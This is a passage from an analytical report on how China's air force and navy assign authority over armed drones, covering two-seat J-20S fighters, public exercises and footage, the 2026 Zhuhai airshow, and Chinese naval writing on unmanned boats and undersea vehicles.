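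The most direct statement about attack orders concerns aircraft other than the J-20S. In 央视新闻's *“航母五件套”未来还可能升级！专家解读“5+X”新模式* (2026), Wei imagines the pilot of a J-15T or J-35 naval fighter directly ordering a GJ-21 stealth drone to fly deep into enemy territory alone and hunt high-value targets. This is clearly an order to attack, but it leaves open whether the drone would need further approval after finding a target. Deep in enemy territory, it might have no communications link for requesting that approval.

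### One seat or two

The main reason for adding a second crew member is workload. Fu thought in 2021 that a pilot in real air combat would be too busy to manage electronic warfare and drone strikes as well. The Aviationist calls it "simply unthinkable" for one pilot to manage drones, act as an airborne command post and carry out the fighter's own mission.

A second person can also supervise the drones continuously. If a missile warning sounds while a drone is approaching the enemy radar, the pilot has to turn, dive and watch the missile, perhaps for half a minute. A rear-seat operator can keep looking at the drone's pictures during that time, although hard turns would make this unpleasant and possibly difficult. When the drone needs approval to drop its bomb, the operator already knows what has happened at the site, while a lone pilot would have to work it out from the beginning.

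Fu also says in China Daily that the rear seat could have backup flight controls in case the main system failed or the pilot was incapacitated. The operator could then bring the fighter home, but would have much less attention for the drones.

*中国先进无人机扎堆亮相珠海* (2026), a Global Times-linked column by 环时枢密院十号, makes the newest version of the workload argument. It was published on December 3, as drones were arriving for that year's Zhuhai airshow. The column predicts that drones will have only limited autonomy in combat for a long time, and it treats the two-seat J-20S and J-16 as practical responses, in contrast to the single-seat American F-22, F-35 and F-47. According to the column, American planners later discussed having one fighter control as many as eight drones instead of two. It quotes US Air Force Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey as saying that the mental burden exceeded what operators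 could process in real time.

A second seat solves only part of the difficulty Cropsey raises. If eight drones asked to fire at once and each request took 20 seconds to judge, a rear-seat operator working alone would reach the last one after 140 seconds. Sharing the requests equally with the pilot would cut that wait to 60 seconds, but the pilot would spend 80 seconds judging them during a fight. The second person helps a great deal with a small team of drones but less with a large one, unless software or a broader approval reduces the number of requests.

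The first arguments against a second seat concern the aircraft itself. Zhang told Fan that earlier generations of fighters needed two-seat versions for training and for work such as searching with radar and firing missiles. Better simulators and automation have since reduced both needs. A second seat also requires a larger canopy, which makes it harder to design a stealthy aircraft that can cruise above the speed of sound. Zhang said the United States considered a two-seat stealth fighter after developing the F-22 but gave up the idea because of cost and other factors. Wang Yanan thought the two-seat J-20 would need a more powerful engine.

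The Beihang engineers designed for a single pilot because a second crew member would similarly add weight and reduce agility. If drones become good enough at flying, searching and sharing out tasks, one pilot could do both crew members' jobs. Part of the team works for the company that builds the J-20, so people close to the two-seater have also explored doing without its second crew member.

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon the drones will improve. The column predicts that their autonomy will remain limited for a long time, which would make a second person worth the weight. The Beihang design depends on more capable software, and a test conducted with the clock stopped gives little reason to think one pilot could already manage both jobs in a real fight. For the next several years, the case for two people looks stronger, at least for small teams.

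China hasn't had to choose between one seat and two. The upgraded single-seat J-20A is mainly for fast attacks to win control of the air, while the two-seat J-20S is for coordination. Wei's idea of a J-35 pilot giving orders to a drone also suggests that Chinese commentators don't consider a second seat essential, since the J-35 has only one.

A dedicated operator can more easily approve shots individually, because they have time to check each target. But the second seat doesn't prove that individual approval is required. The operator could instead approve whole areas in advance and use the extra time to direct more drones.

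### The rear seat in the chain of command

A J-20S on a strike could be in contact with several drones, a command post on the ground and an early-warning aircraft, which carries a large radar and controllers who direct other aircraft. Li names China's KJ series of early-warning aircraft among those the J-20 works with, and Fu says a separate weapons operator would help the J-20S connect to the early-warning system.

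In public descriptions, the J-20S's job overlaps with that of early-warning aircraft. Song says it can serve as a small early-warning platform, and Wang Mingliang says its rear-seat operator assigns tasks to other aircraft, as an early-warning controller might. Wang Mingzhi places the J-20S's command duties in a high-threat environment, which suggests a possible division of roles. A large early-warning aircraft has to stay well back from enemy missiles, so its controllers could direct the wider battle while the J-20S directed the aircraft closest to the enemy. He doesn't say whether the early-warning controllers could overrule the J-20S crew.

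No public account of the J-20S establishes whose decision would stand if the two crew members, the early-warning controller and the ground command post disagreed. In the radar strike, the rear-seat operator might approve a bomb just as the controller reports a friendly helicopter near the site. The command post might still want the radar destroyed because other aircraft will soon need to pass it, while the front-seat pilot might want to leave at once.

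Chinese sources also don't settle which of the two crew members is senior. CCTV has called the person in the rear seat a weapons officer and, in Wei's account, one of "two pilots", while Wang Mingliang calls the same person a system operator. Even a pilot with no formal say over the drones could affect the attack by turning away, since the turn might weaken the data link or take the fighter out of range before the operator had finished checking the target.

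Older Chinese texts offer little guidance on resolving disagreements. The ranking of commands in the 2008 simulation would settle a disagreement between the operator and a drone, but not one between two people. The 2021 PLA Daily article has no procedure for a dispute between the crew and the ground station.

One possible rule would let anyone in the chain stop an attack but only one person approve it. That would favor caution and be fairly easy to remember. But an enemy who could imitate a controller's messages could then stop every attack, so the crew would need a way to check who had sent the order.

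### A Japanese reading of the parade

Aita (2025), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, sees the J-20S as an airborne command center. In *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, which doesn't represent the institute's official view, Aita describes AI helping the rear-seat operator process information and control several drones in real time, with the drones entering dangerous airspace while the fighter stays far behind.

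This matches what Chinese commentators have said, but the parade was weak evidence for it. A J-20S at the head of a formation of J-20s shows that the aircraft flies and that the air force wanted people to notice it. It can't show whether AI assists the operator or how authority over weapons is divided.

Aita also says Chinese officials told a press conference that the J-20S connects to the BeiDou navigation satellites and ground radars over high-capacity links. The supporting note cites a news item published before the parade, with a headline about whether the J-20S would appear. The links are plausible, and the ground command post would need something like them to follow the battle, but the note doesn't establish that officials described them.

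Aita is more alarmed about the future and expects autonomous drones to make strike decisions themselves sooner or later. Aita also judges that China is putting rapid growth in drone numbers ahead of quality, while the United States refines its drones more cautiously. If so, Chinese drones may need closer supervision in their first years of service, which would make the second crew member more useful. An air force with many drones and few two-seat fighters would also feel more pressure to let each operator approve attacks broadly.

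### Commentators without a rulebook

The commentators agree that the J-20S's rear-seat operator will direct drones. This is fairly good evidence of the intended job, because they have relevant experience and state media would probably not keep broadcasting a role that the air force rejected. It is weaker evidence of how the operator would do that job. When Song described the J-20S's abilities, he cited an introduction from AVIC, which has an interest in promoting the aircraft. Zhang thought in 2024 that the J-20S could command drones, but he also said that every country was still exploring how crewed and unmanned aircraft should coordinate.

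China has published no rules on who approves a drone's attack from a J-20S. The PLA may already have detailed instructions, or its pilots may still be working them out. In either case, a television commentator would have little reason to discuss them, so their absence from the broadcasts doesn't mean that the rear-seat operator lacks release authority. CCTV's interviews about the GJ-11's first live firing, in 央视新闻's *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026), were with a drone unit's crew, not a fighter's rear-seat operator.

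## What exercises, images and footage show about who controls the drones

Chinese commentators expect a fighter's crew to direct the drones, but in the exercises and films that China has made public, people on the ground appear to do most of the directing. They fly the drones, and in the one recording that includes orders to attack, a commander who appears to be outside the fighters gives the orders.

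### A drone and two J-16s in 2023

In August 2023, CCTV showed a GJ-2, an armed propeller drone, training with two J-16 fighters. The public hadn't seen such an exercise before, according to Global Times' *PLA Air Force holds integration training with fighter jets, armed recon drone* (2023). The drone took off while the fighters waited behind it, and it later fired missiles at its targets, but CCTV didn't explain what the fighters did.

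The day before, a pro-PLA YouTube channel posted a one-minute video of a drill with the same types of aircraft. *Footage Of Chinese PLA Drill In Which Drone Is Used* (2023), from MEMRI, an American organization that translates foreign media, provides an English transcript of the video's radio traffic. Someone working with the drone, call sign Flying Dragon, reports a suspected target and asks to move closer to identify it. A second person tells Flying Dragon to keep watching and has a unit called Sharp Blade investigate. A soldier then reports a high-value target and requests support from the Eagles, the J-16s. The commander gives the Eagles the target's position and orders them to strike. When someone reports enemy reinforcements, the commander orders Flying Dragon to carry out a second strike.

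The commander decides which aircraft attacks, and so clearly has task authority. The orders to strike also seem to include permission to fire, unless the pilots and the drone's operator had to ask again just before releasing their weapons. The J-16 crews give the drone no orders but act on what it has found, so the drone has more influence over them than they have over it.

The video and the CCTV broadcast may show the same drill, but nothing confirms this. In a drill reported that December, also with J-16s and a GJ-2, target data took a similar route, going to a control tower that then ordered the fighters to strike. The tower held task authority over the fighters, and its order presumably also gave them permission to attack.

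The 2021 PLA Daily article on air teaming proposed replacing this roundabout route with a direct link between fighter and drone. In the YouTube video, five messages come before the order to the J-16s, while the drone's strike takes one request and one order. The drone was probably quicker to use because it was already watching the area and carried its own missiles. The video is edited, though, so we can't time either strike.

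Fu Qianshao, the former air force specialist, told Global Times that data links would let the drone and fighters communicate, transfer data and divide up missions. But he was describing ways they could work together, not this drill. In one of them, the slower drone leaves first and the fighters catch up near the target. If the target is 450 kilometers away, a drone flying at 300 kilometers per hour needs 90 minutes and fighters flying at 900 need 30, so the fighters take off an hour later. The aircraft are then together only for a short time over the target, which gives a fighter crew little reason to take over the drone's controls.

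Another exercise from that summer shows more clearly who operates a GJ-2. According to Global Times (2023), operators far from the airfield searched for, identified and attacked several targets in one flight by remote control. In the Chinese three-part scheme, this counts as having a human in the loop. The operators' regiment also trains link planners, staff officers and support personnel for other drone units. A rear-seat operator in a J-20S would have to work without most of these people or reach them by radio.

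### A J-20 beside two drones at Wuhu

In October 2024, a satellite photographed a J-20 beside two CH-4 drones at Wuhu Air Base in eastern China, home of the PLA's 9th Aviation Brigade. In June 2026, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*, by the analyst Tirk, argued that the brigade had probably helped test tactics for crewed-unmanned teams.

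Tirk also cites a maintainer affiliated with the brigade, who claims that the unit helped validate new combat methods for the J-20, including "coordinated penetration operations" (attempts to get through enemy defenses) with unmanned aircraft. Tirk infers that combat units began taking part in this validation as early as 2024.

The maintainer's claim is better evidence than the image. Someone who services the aircraft is likely to know what flew and what equipment it carried, but less likely to know who had permission to order an attack. The image adds a date and a type of drone, but it doesn't show that the aircraft parked together also flew together. The CH-4s could have been at Wuhu for an unrelated trial, to play the enemy in fighter training, or to film an exercise.

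The CH-4 would also be an odd partner for a J-20 trying to evade air defenses, because it is a propeller drone without a stealthy shape and is far too slow to keep up. If the brigade did fly the two together, the CH-4 may have been a stand-in for a better drone, as an old T-33 trainer was in the American tests of the early 2000s. The brigade could still have used it to test whether a J-20 pilot can receive a drone's pictures and assign it a task. Or the CH-4 could have flown ahead as a decoy to make enemy radars switch on and reveal their positions.

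Either trial would mainly concern task authority. The CH-4's ground crew could keep flying it and controlling any weapons while the J-20 pilot told them what was needed. The word "validation" also suggests that the air force was still finding out which methods worked, so it may eventually divide decisions differently than it did in 2024.

### The wingman drones in the September 2025 parade

The drones in the Beijing parade of September 3, 2025 passed on the ground, so spectators could judge their shape and size but not how they were controlled. Some may not have been real aircraft. *China's New Drone Wingmen Look Set For Military Parade Unveiling* (2025), from the American defense website The War Zone (TWZ), describes a June 11 satellite image of a base near Beijing where the PLA prepares for parades. The image shows wingman drones "or at least mockups thereof".

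The GJ-11 that the air force showed in the Beijing parade was a mockup, according to TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* (2025), but three real ones were in Tibet at the time. Satellite images show them from August 6 to September 5 at Shigatse, a joint military and civilian airport near the Indian border.

China soon supplied stronger evidence for some of the crewed aircraft in the parade. Janes (2025) notes that on September 22 the PLA released footage of the naval J-35, the J-15T and the KJ-600 early-warning aircraft taking off from the carrier Fujian. Some of the better evidence for the new wingman drones comes from foreign satellite images. TWZ's *China’s Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base* (2026) describes a tailless unmanned fighter, about the size of a light or medium crewed one, that has been very active at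 the Malan test base in Xinjiang. It closely resembles one of the parade drones.

Janes reads the parade as apparent confirmation that specialized air force and navy units are adopting such drones. That would matter for control because a specialized unit has its own operators and commanders, who may be reluctant to hand an armed drone to a fighter crew from another unit. It would be simplest for them to keep flying the drone themselves and take requests from the fighter crew.

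### A GJ-11 flies with a J-20 and a J-16D

On November 11, 2025, the air force released an anniversary film in which a GJ-11 flies with a J-20 and a J-16D, an electronic warfare aircraft that can jam enemy radars. Wei calls it the first footage of Chinese crewed and unmanned aircraft working together in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20* (South China Morning Post). CCTV footage from two years earlier shows the GJ-2 and J-16s on the airfield and the GJ-2 firing, but does not show them flying in formation.

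The GJ-11 flies ahead of the other two, as a loyal wingman would in an attack on air defenses. Song Zhongping later called the three aircraft a perfect combination for breaking through such defenses. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) includes the film's one short radio exchange. A controller, either on the ground or in an early-warning aircraft, tells the J-20 pilot that the drone has reached "position 6". The pilot answers that cooperation with the drone is established. Wei translates the reply as "already collaborating".

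Until that moment, the J-20 pilot doesn't seem to have been in charge of the drone, since someone else had to report where it was. According to The Aviationist, it is unclear whether the GJ-11 was flying autonomously or being controlled from the ground before the pilot "took over". The pilot may also never have taken over, since "cooperation" could mean that a data link had started working, or only that the drone was in its place in the formation. Nobody in the exchange gives the drone a task or asks for permission to fire.

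The J-20 in the film has one seat. The Aviationist concludes that single-seat fighters can also coordinate with drones, and the footage supports this, at least for formation flying. In a caption, the site also claims that the film shows a single-seat J-20 controlling the drone, as the J-20S does in a CCTV animation. The footage doesn't support that claim, because a ground operator or the drone's own software could have kept the GJ-11 in formation. The J-20 also wasn't the obvious choice for a controller, since the J-16D beside it had a second crew member and TWZ names the J-16 among the likely aircraft for the job.

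In a separate sequence, the same film shows a J-20 launching an air-to-air missile, probably a PL-15, from its internal bay. The GJ-11 fires nothing. A viewer could easily mistake the two sequences for footage of a team in combat training.

According to Global Times, CCTV now presents the film as the point at which the air force revealed that the GJ-11 had entered service and officially began a new model of crewed-unmanned operations. TWZ wrote at the time that the video alone couldn't prove operational use, though the month at Shigatse pointed to at least operational testing. CCTV's account has since become more credible because a drone unit has fired live weapons from the aircraft.

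### Live fire from a mobile cabin

CCTV revealed the GJ-11's first live-fire strike on November 9, 2026. The operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, are among the first women the air force has trained to fly drones. They had finished their conversion training in five months and, with their comrades, hit the target with the first shot. Global Times reports that in a later broadcast, the commentator Zhang Xuefeng said the hit took place in training and argued that it meant the GJ-11 had achieved combat capability. One hit is weak evidence for that claim, because it shows only that the drone, the weapon and the crew worked together once, against a presumably undefended target.

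According to CCTV, the operators control the entire flight from their transportable cabin, sending instructions that adjust the drone's pitch and bank as conditions change. A training session usually lasts more than six hours.

In the animation that CCTV broadcast in 2022, a J-20 with a second crew member leads a formation of stealth drones in a strike. In the live-fire mission, operators flew the drone from a cabin, and the Global Times accounts mention no fighter. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, notes that China was promoting the live-fire strike and the drone's teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters at the same time. The drone has flown with fighters and has hit a target, but no public account describes it hitting a target for a fighter crew.

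Shi and Fu steered the drone and probably released the weapon. They may have authorized the release themselves, or an officer in the cabin or a headquarters may have done so. On a firing range, planners usually choose the target before takeoff, and safety staff have to clear the area. So even with a full recording of the approval, we would know little about who would approve a wartime strike on a radar that the drone had just discovered.

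The cabin and the cockpit could share control of the drone. The 2021 PLA Daily article describes an intermediate stage in which the rear station flies the drone while the fighter may control its weapons. If a GJ-11 operated this way beside a J-20S, the cabin crew would handle the pitching and banking for hours, and the J-20S's back-seat operator would need to deal with the drone only when it had found something to attack.

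This arrangement depends on two links, and jamming could break either. If the drone lost its link to the cabin, it would have to fly itself. If it lost its link to the fighter, the cabin crew could still control its flight, but the fighter's crew could not approve a shot unless the cabin crew took back that power. Moving the cabin closer to the fighting would strengthen the first link. Over a direct radio connection, a signal from 100 kilometers away arrives sixteen times as strong as one of the same power from 400 kilometers. Moving it closer would also put the cabin within range of more enemy missiles, and a transmitter in regular use gives away its position.

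### What the FH-97A's maker says about permission to attack

The FH-97A has almost certainly flown, since the images Newdick describes show it taking off. On December 4, 2026, CGTN's *Advanced FH-97A UAV to debut at upcoming Airshow China* (2026) announced that it would make its public debut at the Zhuhai airshow, although a display model with the same name had been shown there in 2022.

The original FH-97, which Feihong showed as a mockup in 2021, had an air intake on its back and closely resembled the American XQ-58A. The FH-97A of 2022 had intakes on its sides and looked more like the Australian MQ-28. Feihong presented it as better suited to air combat. The aircraft at Zhuhai in 2026 largely returns to the first layout. Newdick suggests that the reason may be cost or a wish for a more mature design. The 2022 version might also still be in development alongside it. Photographs show air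 force markings on the new airframe. If the markings are authentic, they could mean that the air force is evaluating it.

Feihong's description of how the FH-97A attacks is more direct about human permission than most commentary on the J-20S. According to Newdick's summary, the drone can detect and engage targets on its own once a human operator has authorized the action.

What the operator approves depends on when the approval comes. Suppose the FH-97A flies ahead of a J-20S to look for an air-defense radar. If it finds the radar, reports it and then receives permission to attack, the operator has approved an attack on a particular target. The Beihang simulation worked this way, with the request coming after the drone had locked on. If the operator instead authorizes both the search and the attack at the start, the drone chooses what to hit.

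Newdick describes detection as one of the steps that follow the approval, which favors the second reading. But this is a journalist's summary of a company's claim, and Feihong may have meant only that nothing fires without permission. The operator could be in a fighter or at a ground station.

Feihong is also developing software called Hongshan that manages groups of unmanned vehicles. At the 2024 airshow, the company used it to demonstrate coordinated drone swarm flights. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the upgraded version can connect drones, ground vehicles and boats and use AI to complete several tasks. If Feihong put it on a group of FH-97As, the software could take over some of the task assignment that commentators give to the J-20S's rear-seat operator. The company would then have to decide whether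 one human authorization covered a single drone or the whole group.

### The 2026 Zhuhai airshow

Several other possible wingmen have appeared in connection with the 16th Zhuhai airshow, scheduled for December 7 to 13, 2026. One is the GJ-12, which appears in *Airshow China* (2026), a commentary published by China Military, the PLA's English-language news site. Liang (2026) covers two drones without public names in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*. Fan and Liang (2026) describe two AVIC models in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*.

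| Aircraft | What was at the show | Possible role |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-12 | A new drone in two variants | Loyal wingman |
| Unnamed drone with a diamond-shaped nose | An aircraft with no visible weapons bay | Wingman, scout or stealthy practice target |
| Unnamed drone with a V-shaped tail | A type from the 2025 parade | Loyal wingman |
| Light dual-mode fighter | Models of a crewed and an unmanned version | One crewed fighter commanding several unmanned copies |

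Fu Qianshao doubts that the drone with the diamond-shaped nose is a wingman, because missiles under its wings would spoil its stealth. But a wingman can jam, scout or draw fire without carrying missiles. A fighter crew can have full task authority over a drone used only in these ways, since there is no weapons release to authorize. Fu also doubts that the drone is a scout, because he can't see any windows for cameras, though the nose seems to have room for a radar.

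AVIC's light fighter takes a different approach to command by using a shared design for its manned and unmanned versions. Both would come off the same production line, have a top speed of Mach 1.5 and carry about 600 kilograms of weapons internally. The unmanned version could carry extra fuel in place of the cockpit equipment. A military expert told Fan and Liang that the shared design would simplify command and control, because pilots would know the limits of the aircraft they were directing. This should help a pilot judge whether a drone can reach a target in time or turn away from a missile. It would help less with confirming that the target is the right one, which depends on the drone's sensors and the pictures it sends back.

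China Military commentator Shi Hong writes that teaming "takes shape across every domain" at the show, and gives the example of loyal wingmen flying ahead of crewed fighters to suppress air defenses and attack ground targets. He is describing what the exhibits are meant to do. *China's homegrown aviation prowess on full display at Airshow China 2026* (Liang and Fan, 2026) names only crewed aircraft among the opening day's performers, including the J-35A, the J-20A and the Y-20B transport. In November, Zhang Xuefeng had said it would be worth watching whether the GJ-11 came to Zhuhai and flew in formation with other fighters, but Liang and Fan's report on the first day mentions no such flight.

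A joint flight by a fighter and a drone later in the week would show that the organizers trusted the drone near a crowd. They would probably want a ground operator ready to take over for safety, so the fighter could easily appear to be leading the drone while someone on the ground was flying it.

### Rudimentary in 2025, possibly further along in 2026

In 2025, analysts judged that Chinese teaming was still rudimentary in practice. That fits the 2023 drills, in which people elsewhere directed a drone and two fighters to take turns. In June 2026, Tirk judged that the air force had "likely made significant progress" in developing effective concepts and tactics.

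The main evidence for Tirk's judgment is the maintainer's account and the Wuhu image. Both concern 2024, so the earlier judgment may have been out of date when analysts made it. The two judgments may differ partly because outsiders had learned more, and not only because the air force could do more. The anniversary film, released between the two, showed a stealth drone flying with two modern combat aircraft. The GJ-11's live-fire strike and the images of the new FH-97A in flight became public only after Tirk's article. They make his judgment look somewhat better, because tactics for stealthy wingmen are of little use without the drones.

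Most of the newer evidence is about the aircraft. Public evidence about who controls them has changed much less since 2023. A commander ordered the strikes in the YouTube video, a controller reported the drone's position in the 2025 film, and operators in a cabin flew the GJ-11 in 2026.

Tirk and the earlier analysts could both be right. A fighter brigade can make real progress on tactics while ground crews fly the drones, because its pilots still have to learn where a drone should be, when it should attack and how to stay out of its way. They can radio the ground crews to ask for what they need. The J-20 pilots at Wuhu might therefore have become quite good at fighting beside drones without ever commanding one. Footage like the 2023 video, but with a J-20 crew giving the drone its orders, would be much stronger evidence that pilots had gained that authority.

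## How the PLA Navy pairs crewed warships with unmanned vessels and aircraft

In naval teaming, a crewed destroyer, submarine or patrol aircraft works with unmanned vessels or aircraft on the water, under it or above it. Chinese naval writers deal mainly with unmanned surface vessels and with unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs), some of which carry torpedoes. Most of what they publish is theory from naval academies, shipbuilding institutes and the navy's research units. Some of it is more explicit than the public commentary on the J-20S about who orders an attack.

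### One engagement from search to second strike

Xie, Yang and Gong (2019), in *Underwater Attack–Defense Confrontation System and Its Future Development*, describe how a submarine or other crewed platform could control a stretch of sea with a group of UUVs. Xie and Gong work at the China Ship Development and Design Center in Wuhan, where they also co-wrote a review of unmanned swarms at sea, *Research advances in the development status and key technology* (Xie, Tao and colleagues, 2021). Their engagement runs as follows:

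1. The UUVs form their own network, move ahead and search the area along routes planned in advance.
2. They detect a target and keep tracking it.
3. They relay the target information back to the crewed platform.
4. The crewed platform makes the decision and orders the UUVs to attack.
5. The UUVs attack.
6. The crewed platform assesses the damage and decides whether to strike again.

Here, personnel on the crewed platform authorize both the first and second strikes, but it's less clear who identifies the target. If the UUVs send back a recording of the target's sound, a sonar operator can judge whether it is an enemy submarine. If they send only a position and the label "hostile submarine", their software has already made the identification, and the captain approves the attack without anyone aboard having heard the target.

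In their general account of underwater combat, Xie, Yang and Gong write that an attacker fires either on instructions from a higher command post or under a "preset attack strategy". A preset strategy would let a UUV attack without a new order, but they don't specify when it would apply.

Their other scenario is an ambush of an aircraft carrier group. Weapons lie dormant on or near the seabed for a long time until a remote signal wakes them in wartime. Once the carriers are within range, a command boat in the rear sends a strike order with target information, and the weapons fire torpedoes or missiles. The boat stays out of danger, assesses the result and decides whether to move in for a second attack. The approval is fairly narrow because the order indicates a target. If the signal never arrives, the weapons presumably stay where they are, so a broken link would cause a missed chance rather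 than an unapproved shot.

Both scenarios need a working underwater link. Xie, Yang and Gong propose a network of a few surface buoys and many seabed buoys connected by thin optical fiber, an idea they take from a DARPA project. They want it to carry data over hundreds of kilometers at depths of more than 3,000 meters. A commander could then keep approving attacks, but only where China had laid the network and the enemy hadn't found and cut it.

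### A destroyer with unmanned boats ahead

On the surface, radio works but the curve of the Earth gets in the way. Two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ meters can usually reach each other directly over about

4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometers.

A destroyer with an antenna 30 meters up could talk directly to a small boat with a 5-meter mast up to about 32 kilometers away. Beyond that, the boat needs a satellite or a relay. A drone circling at 1,000 meters could connect to the boat from about 139 kilometers away and to the destroyer from about 153, so with the drone between them, a boat almost 300 kilometers from the destroyer could still send pictures and receive orders. High waves shorten these distances, and Qiu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Key Technologies of Maritime Unmanned Systems*, warn that many widely spaced boats are very difficult to network. Qiu works at the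 Naval Research Institute.

Surface combat is slower than air combat, which gives a warship's crew more time to decide. A warship moving at 15 meters per second covers 900 meters in a minute, while two fighters flying at each other close 36 kilometers. If a scouting boat finds a suspicious ship, the destroyer's officers may have several minutes to study the pictures, ask for a closer look and decide. They have much less time once somebody fires, because an anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters per second and detected at 30 kilometers arrives in 100 seconds.

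Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Research on collaborative control of manned/unmanned boats on the surface*, propose a way to divide work between crewed and unmanned ships and set out where the two interact. Two of them belong to PLA Unit 92942 and two to Harbin Engineering University. They organize decisions around the OODA loop, a cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, and work through two missions, reconnaissance with early warning and a joint attack. In the abstract they call the framework "hybrid" decision-making, which implies that both crewed and unmanned ships make some decisions, but they don't say there who approves fire in the attack.

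Steering has advanced further. Feng also co-wrote *Advances and frontiers of key technologies in intelligent navigation for unmanned surface vehicles* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which draws on autonomous voyages by unmanned ships on the order of 100 and 1,000 kilometers. A ship that can sail 1,000 kilometers by itself doesn't need someone on the destroyer to steer it, but these voyages involved sensing, planning and moving, so they provide no evidence about weapons.

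Zhou, Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Development of Unmanned Surface Vehicle in U.S.military and their operational application*, conclude from American exercises that control centers on shore or aboard ship will keep operating US unmanned vessels remotely while the vessels' autonomy gradually improves. They also expect the vessels to serve as floating magazines for other platforms. A destroyer's crew could retain release authority over such a vessel's weapons, choosing the target and ordering the launch. Zhou and Zhang are at China's National University of Defense Technology, but their forecast concerns the US Navy, not the PLA Navy.

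Some unmanned boats would be unarmed. In navy-funded research, Liu, Yang and Guo (2019) designed six typical electronic warfare missions for unmanned boats in *无人艇在电子战中的应用*. A destroyer that sends such a boat to jam a radar exercises task authority, but there is no risk of a mistaken shot unless the boat also carries weapons.

### Patrol aircraft and the submarines they hunt

Xu, Pan and Wu (2018), from the Naval Aviation University and the Naval Command College, pair a large crewed antisubmarine aircraft with drones in *Analysis on manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative operation in antisubmarine warfare*. They do so because an antisubmarine aircraft can listen to only about a tenth of the sonar buoys it carries. An aircraft carrying 80 buoys could monitor about eight at a time, and drones could listen to the others.

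| Mode | What the drones do | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward search | Search a wide area with infrared, magnetic and other sensors | Flies to the contact, identifies it and attacks |
| Buoy monitoring | Listen to the buoys until one picks up a submarine | Drops the buoys, then locates the submarine precisely with active ones |
| Divided search | Search sectors of their own along preset routes | Searches another sector, watches the drones and changes their routes |
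| Jamming and decoys | Jam enemy aircraft and missile radars, or imitate a large aircraft | Plans the jamming and carries on the hunt |
| Relay | Pass messages between aircraft, ships and headquarters | Stays in contact beyond its own radio range |

The first mode gives the clearest account of identification in this naval literature. The drone reports a trace of a submarine, and the crew flies to the spot, establishes what it is and attacks with the aircraft's own weapons. The drone saves the crew hours of searching but leaves the judgment to them. Sending the crew to check takes time, though, and the submarine can move or go quiet while the aircraft is on its way.

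Xu, Pan and Wu also mention the reverse, in which the crewed aircraft guides a drone that carries an antisubmarine weapon and attacks the submarine directly. They don't describe how the attack is approved, but approval would probably come from the aircraft's crew, because they write that a drone's software can't yet replace human thinking and judgment and that the aircraft must command the drone without interruption. Continuous command is realistic here because the aircraft and the drone are both in the air and can use a direct radio link.

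### Why a UUV may have to decide on its own

Radio barely penetrates seawater, so UUVs mostly communicate by sound. Sound travels at roughly 1,500 meters per second there, so a message takes 20 seconds to reach a UUV 30 kilometers from its submarine, and the reply takes another 20. Low data rates are a bigger problem. At 1,000 bits per second, a 50-kilobyte sonar image takes 400 seconds to send, during which a ship at 15 knots moves about 3 kilometers. Better links are possible in places. *Cross-domain Collaborative Application and Technology Development of Maritime Unmanned Systems* lists a 2017 American project that aimed for at least a kilobyte per second between an underwater vehicle and an aircraft more than 27 kilometers apart. At that rate, the same image would take 50 seconds to send.

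A captain could order an attack over even the slower link, but would see little of what the unmanned underwater vehicle was about to attack.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking by Unmanned Undersea Vehicle*, draw the strongest conclusion from this. They teach and research at the Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao, and they write that a UUV has to make its torpedo attack decisions by itself. By this they mean several choices that officers make on a crewed submarine:

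- **How urgently to attack.** A submarine that is in danger fires quickly with a rougher estimate of the target's movement. A UUV is cheaper and risks no crew, so it should usually take its time.
- **Which torpedo to use.** A crewed submarine can steer some torpedoes through a wire. Ma and colleagues consider this too difficult for a UUV with current technology and recommend torpedoes that home in on sound, fired in pairs.
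- **Where to fire from.** The UUV is hard to detect and can afford to get close, so it should choose the position with the best chance of a hit.
- **How to get there.** On a submarine, the commander keeps adjusting the approach with the help of a computer. The UUV's link is too poor for that, so its software must adjust the approach.

Ma and colleagues don't discuss how the choice of torpedo affects control after launch. With a wire-guided torpedo, a submarine's crew can correct its course or turn it away. A homing torpedo without a wire follows whatever target its own sensor selects, so even if a commander approved the launch, nobody could easily abort the attack afterwards.

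None of the four choices is quite the same as permission to fire, and the missions that Ma and colleagues describe often include an order to attack. In one, a submarine places several UUVs near a shipping channel, where they wait or patrol slowly. They surface at intervals to fix their position, send data and receive instructions. When they find a target, they can 听令自主攻击, "attack autonomously on orders". A person gives the order and the UUV does everything else. But if the UUV surfaced every six hours, an enemy submarine moving at 3 meters per second could travel 65 kilometers between contacts, so an order to attack it would nearly always come too late. The UUV could surface early to request an order, at some risk of discovery, or its commander could order it in advance to attack any enemy submarine that passes.

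In their discussion of trust, Ma and colleagues write that UUVs usually control their weapons in one of two modes. In the semi-autonomous mode, which they call "human in the loop", the commander can intervene in the launch as the situation requires. In the autonomous mode, which they call "human on the loop", the vehicle launches the weapon by itself while the commander only monitors. Both labels are looser than in the three-part scheme that other Chinese writers use, so an officer trained on one set of definitions could seriously misread a document that used the other.

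In both modes, they say, people have much less control over the launch than on a crewed vessel, and giving launch authority to an autonomous weapon is "a very serious matter". They propose making the machine's decisions accurate and trustworthy, but don't call for a person to approve each launch. They favor machine learning but admit that its reasoning still falls short of engineering standards, so they want to combine it with simulation and older optimization methods.

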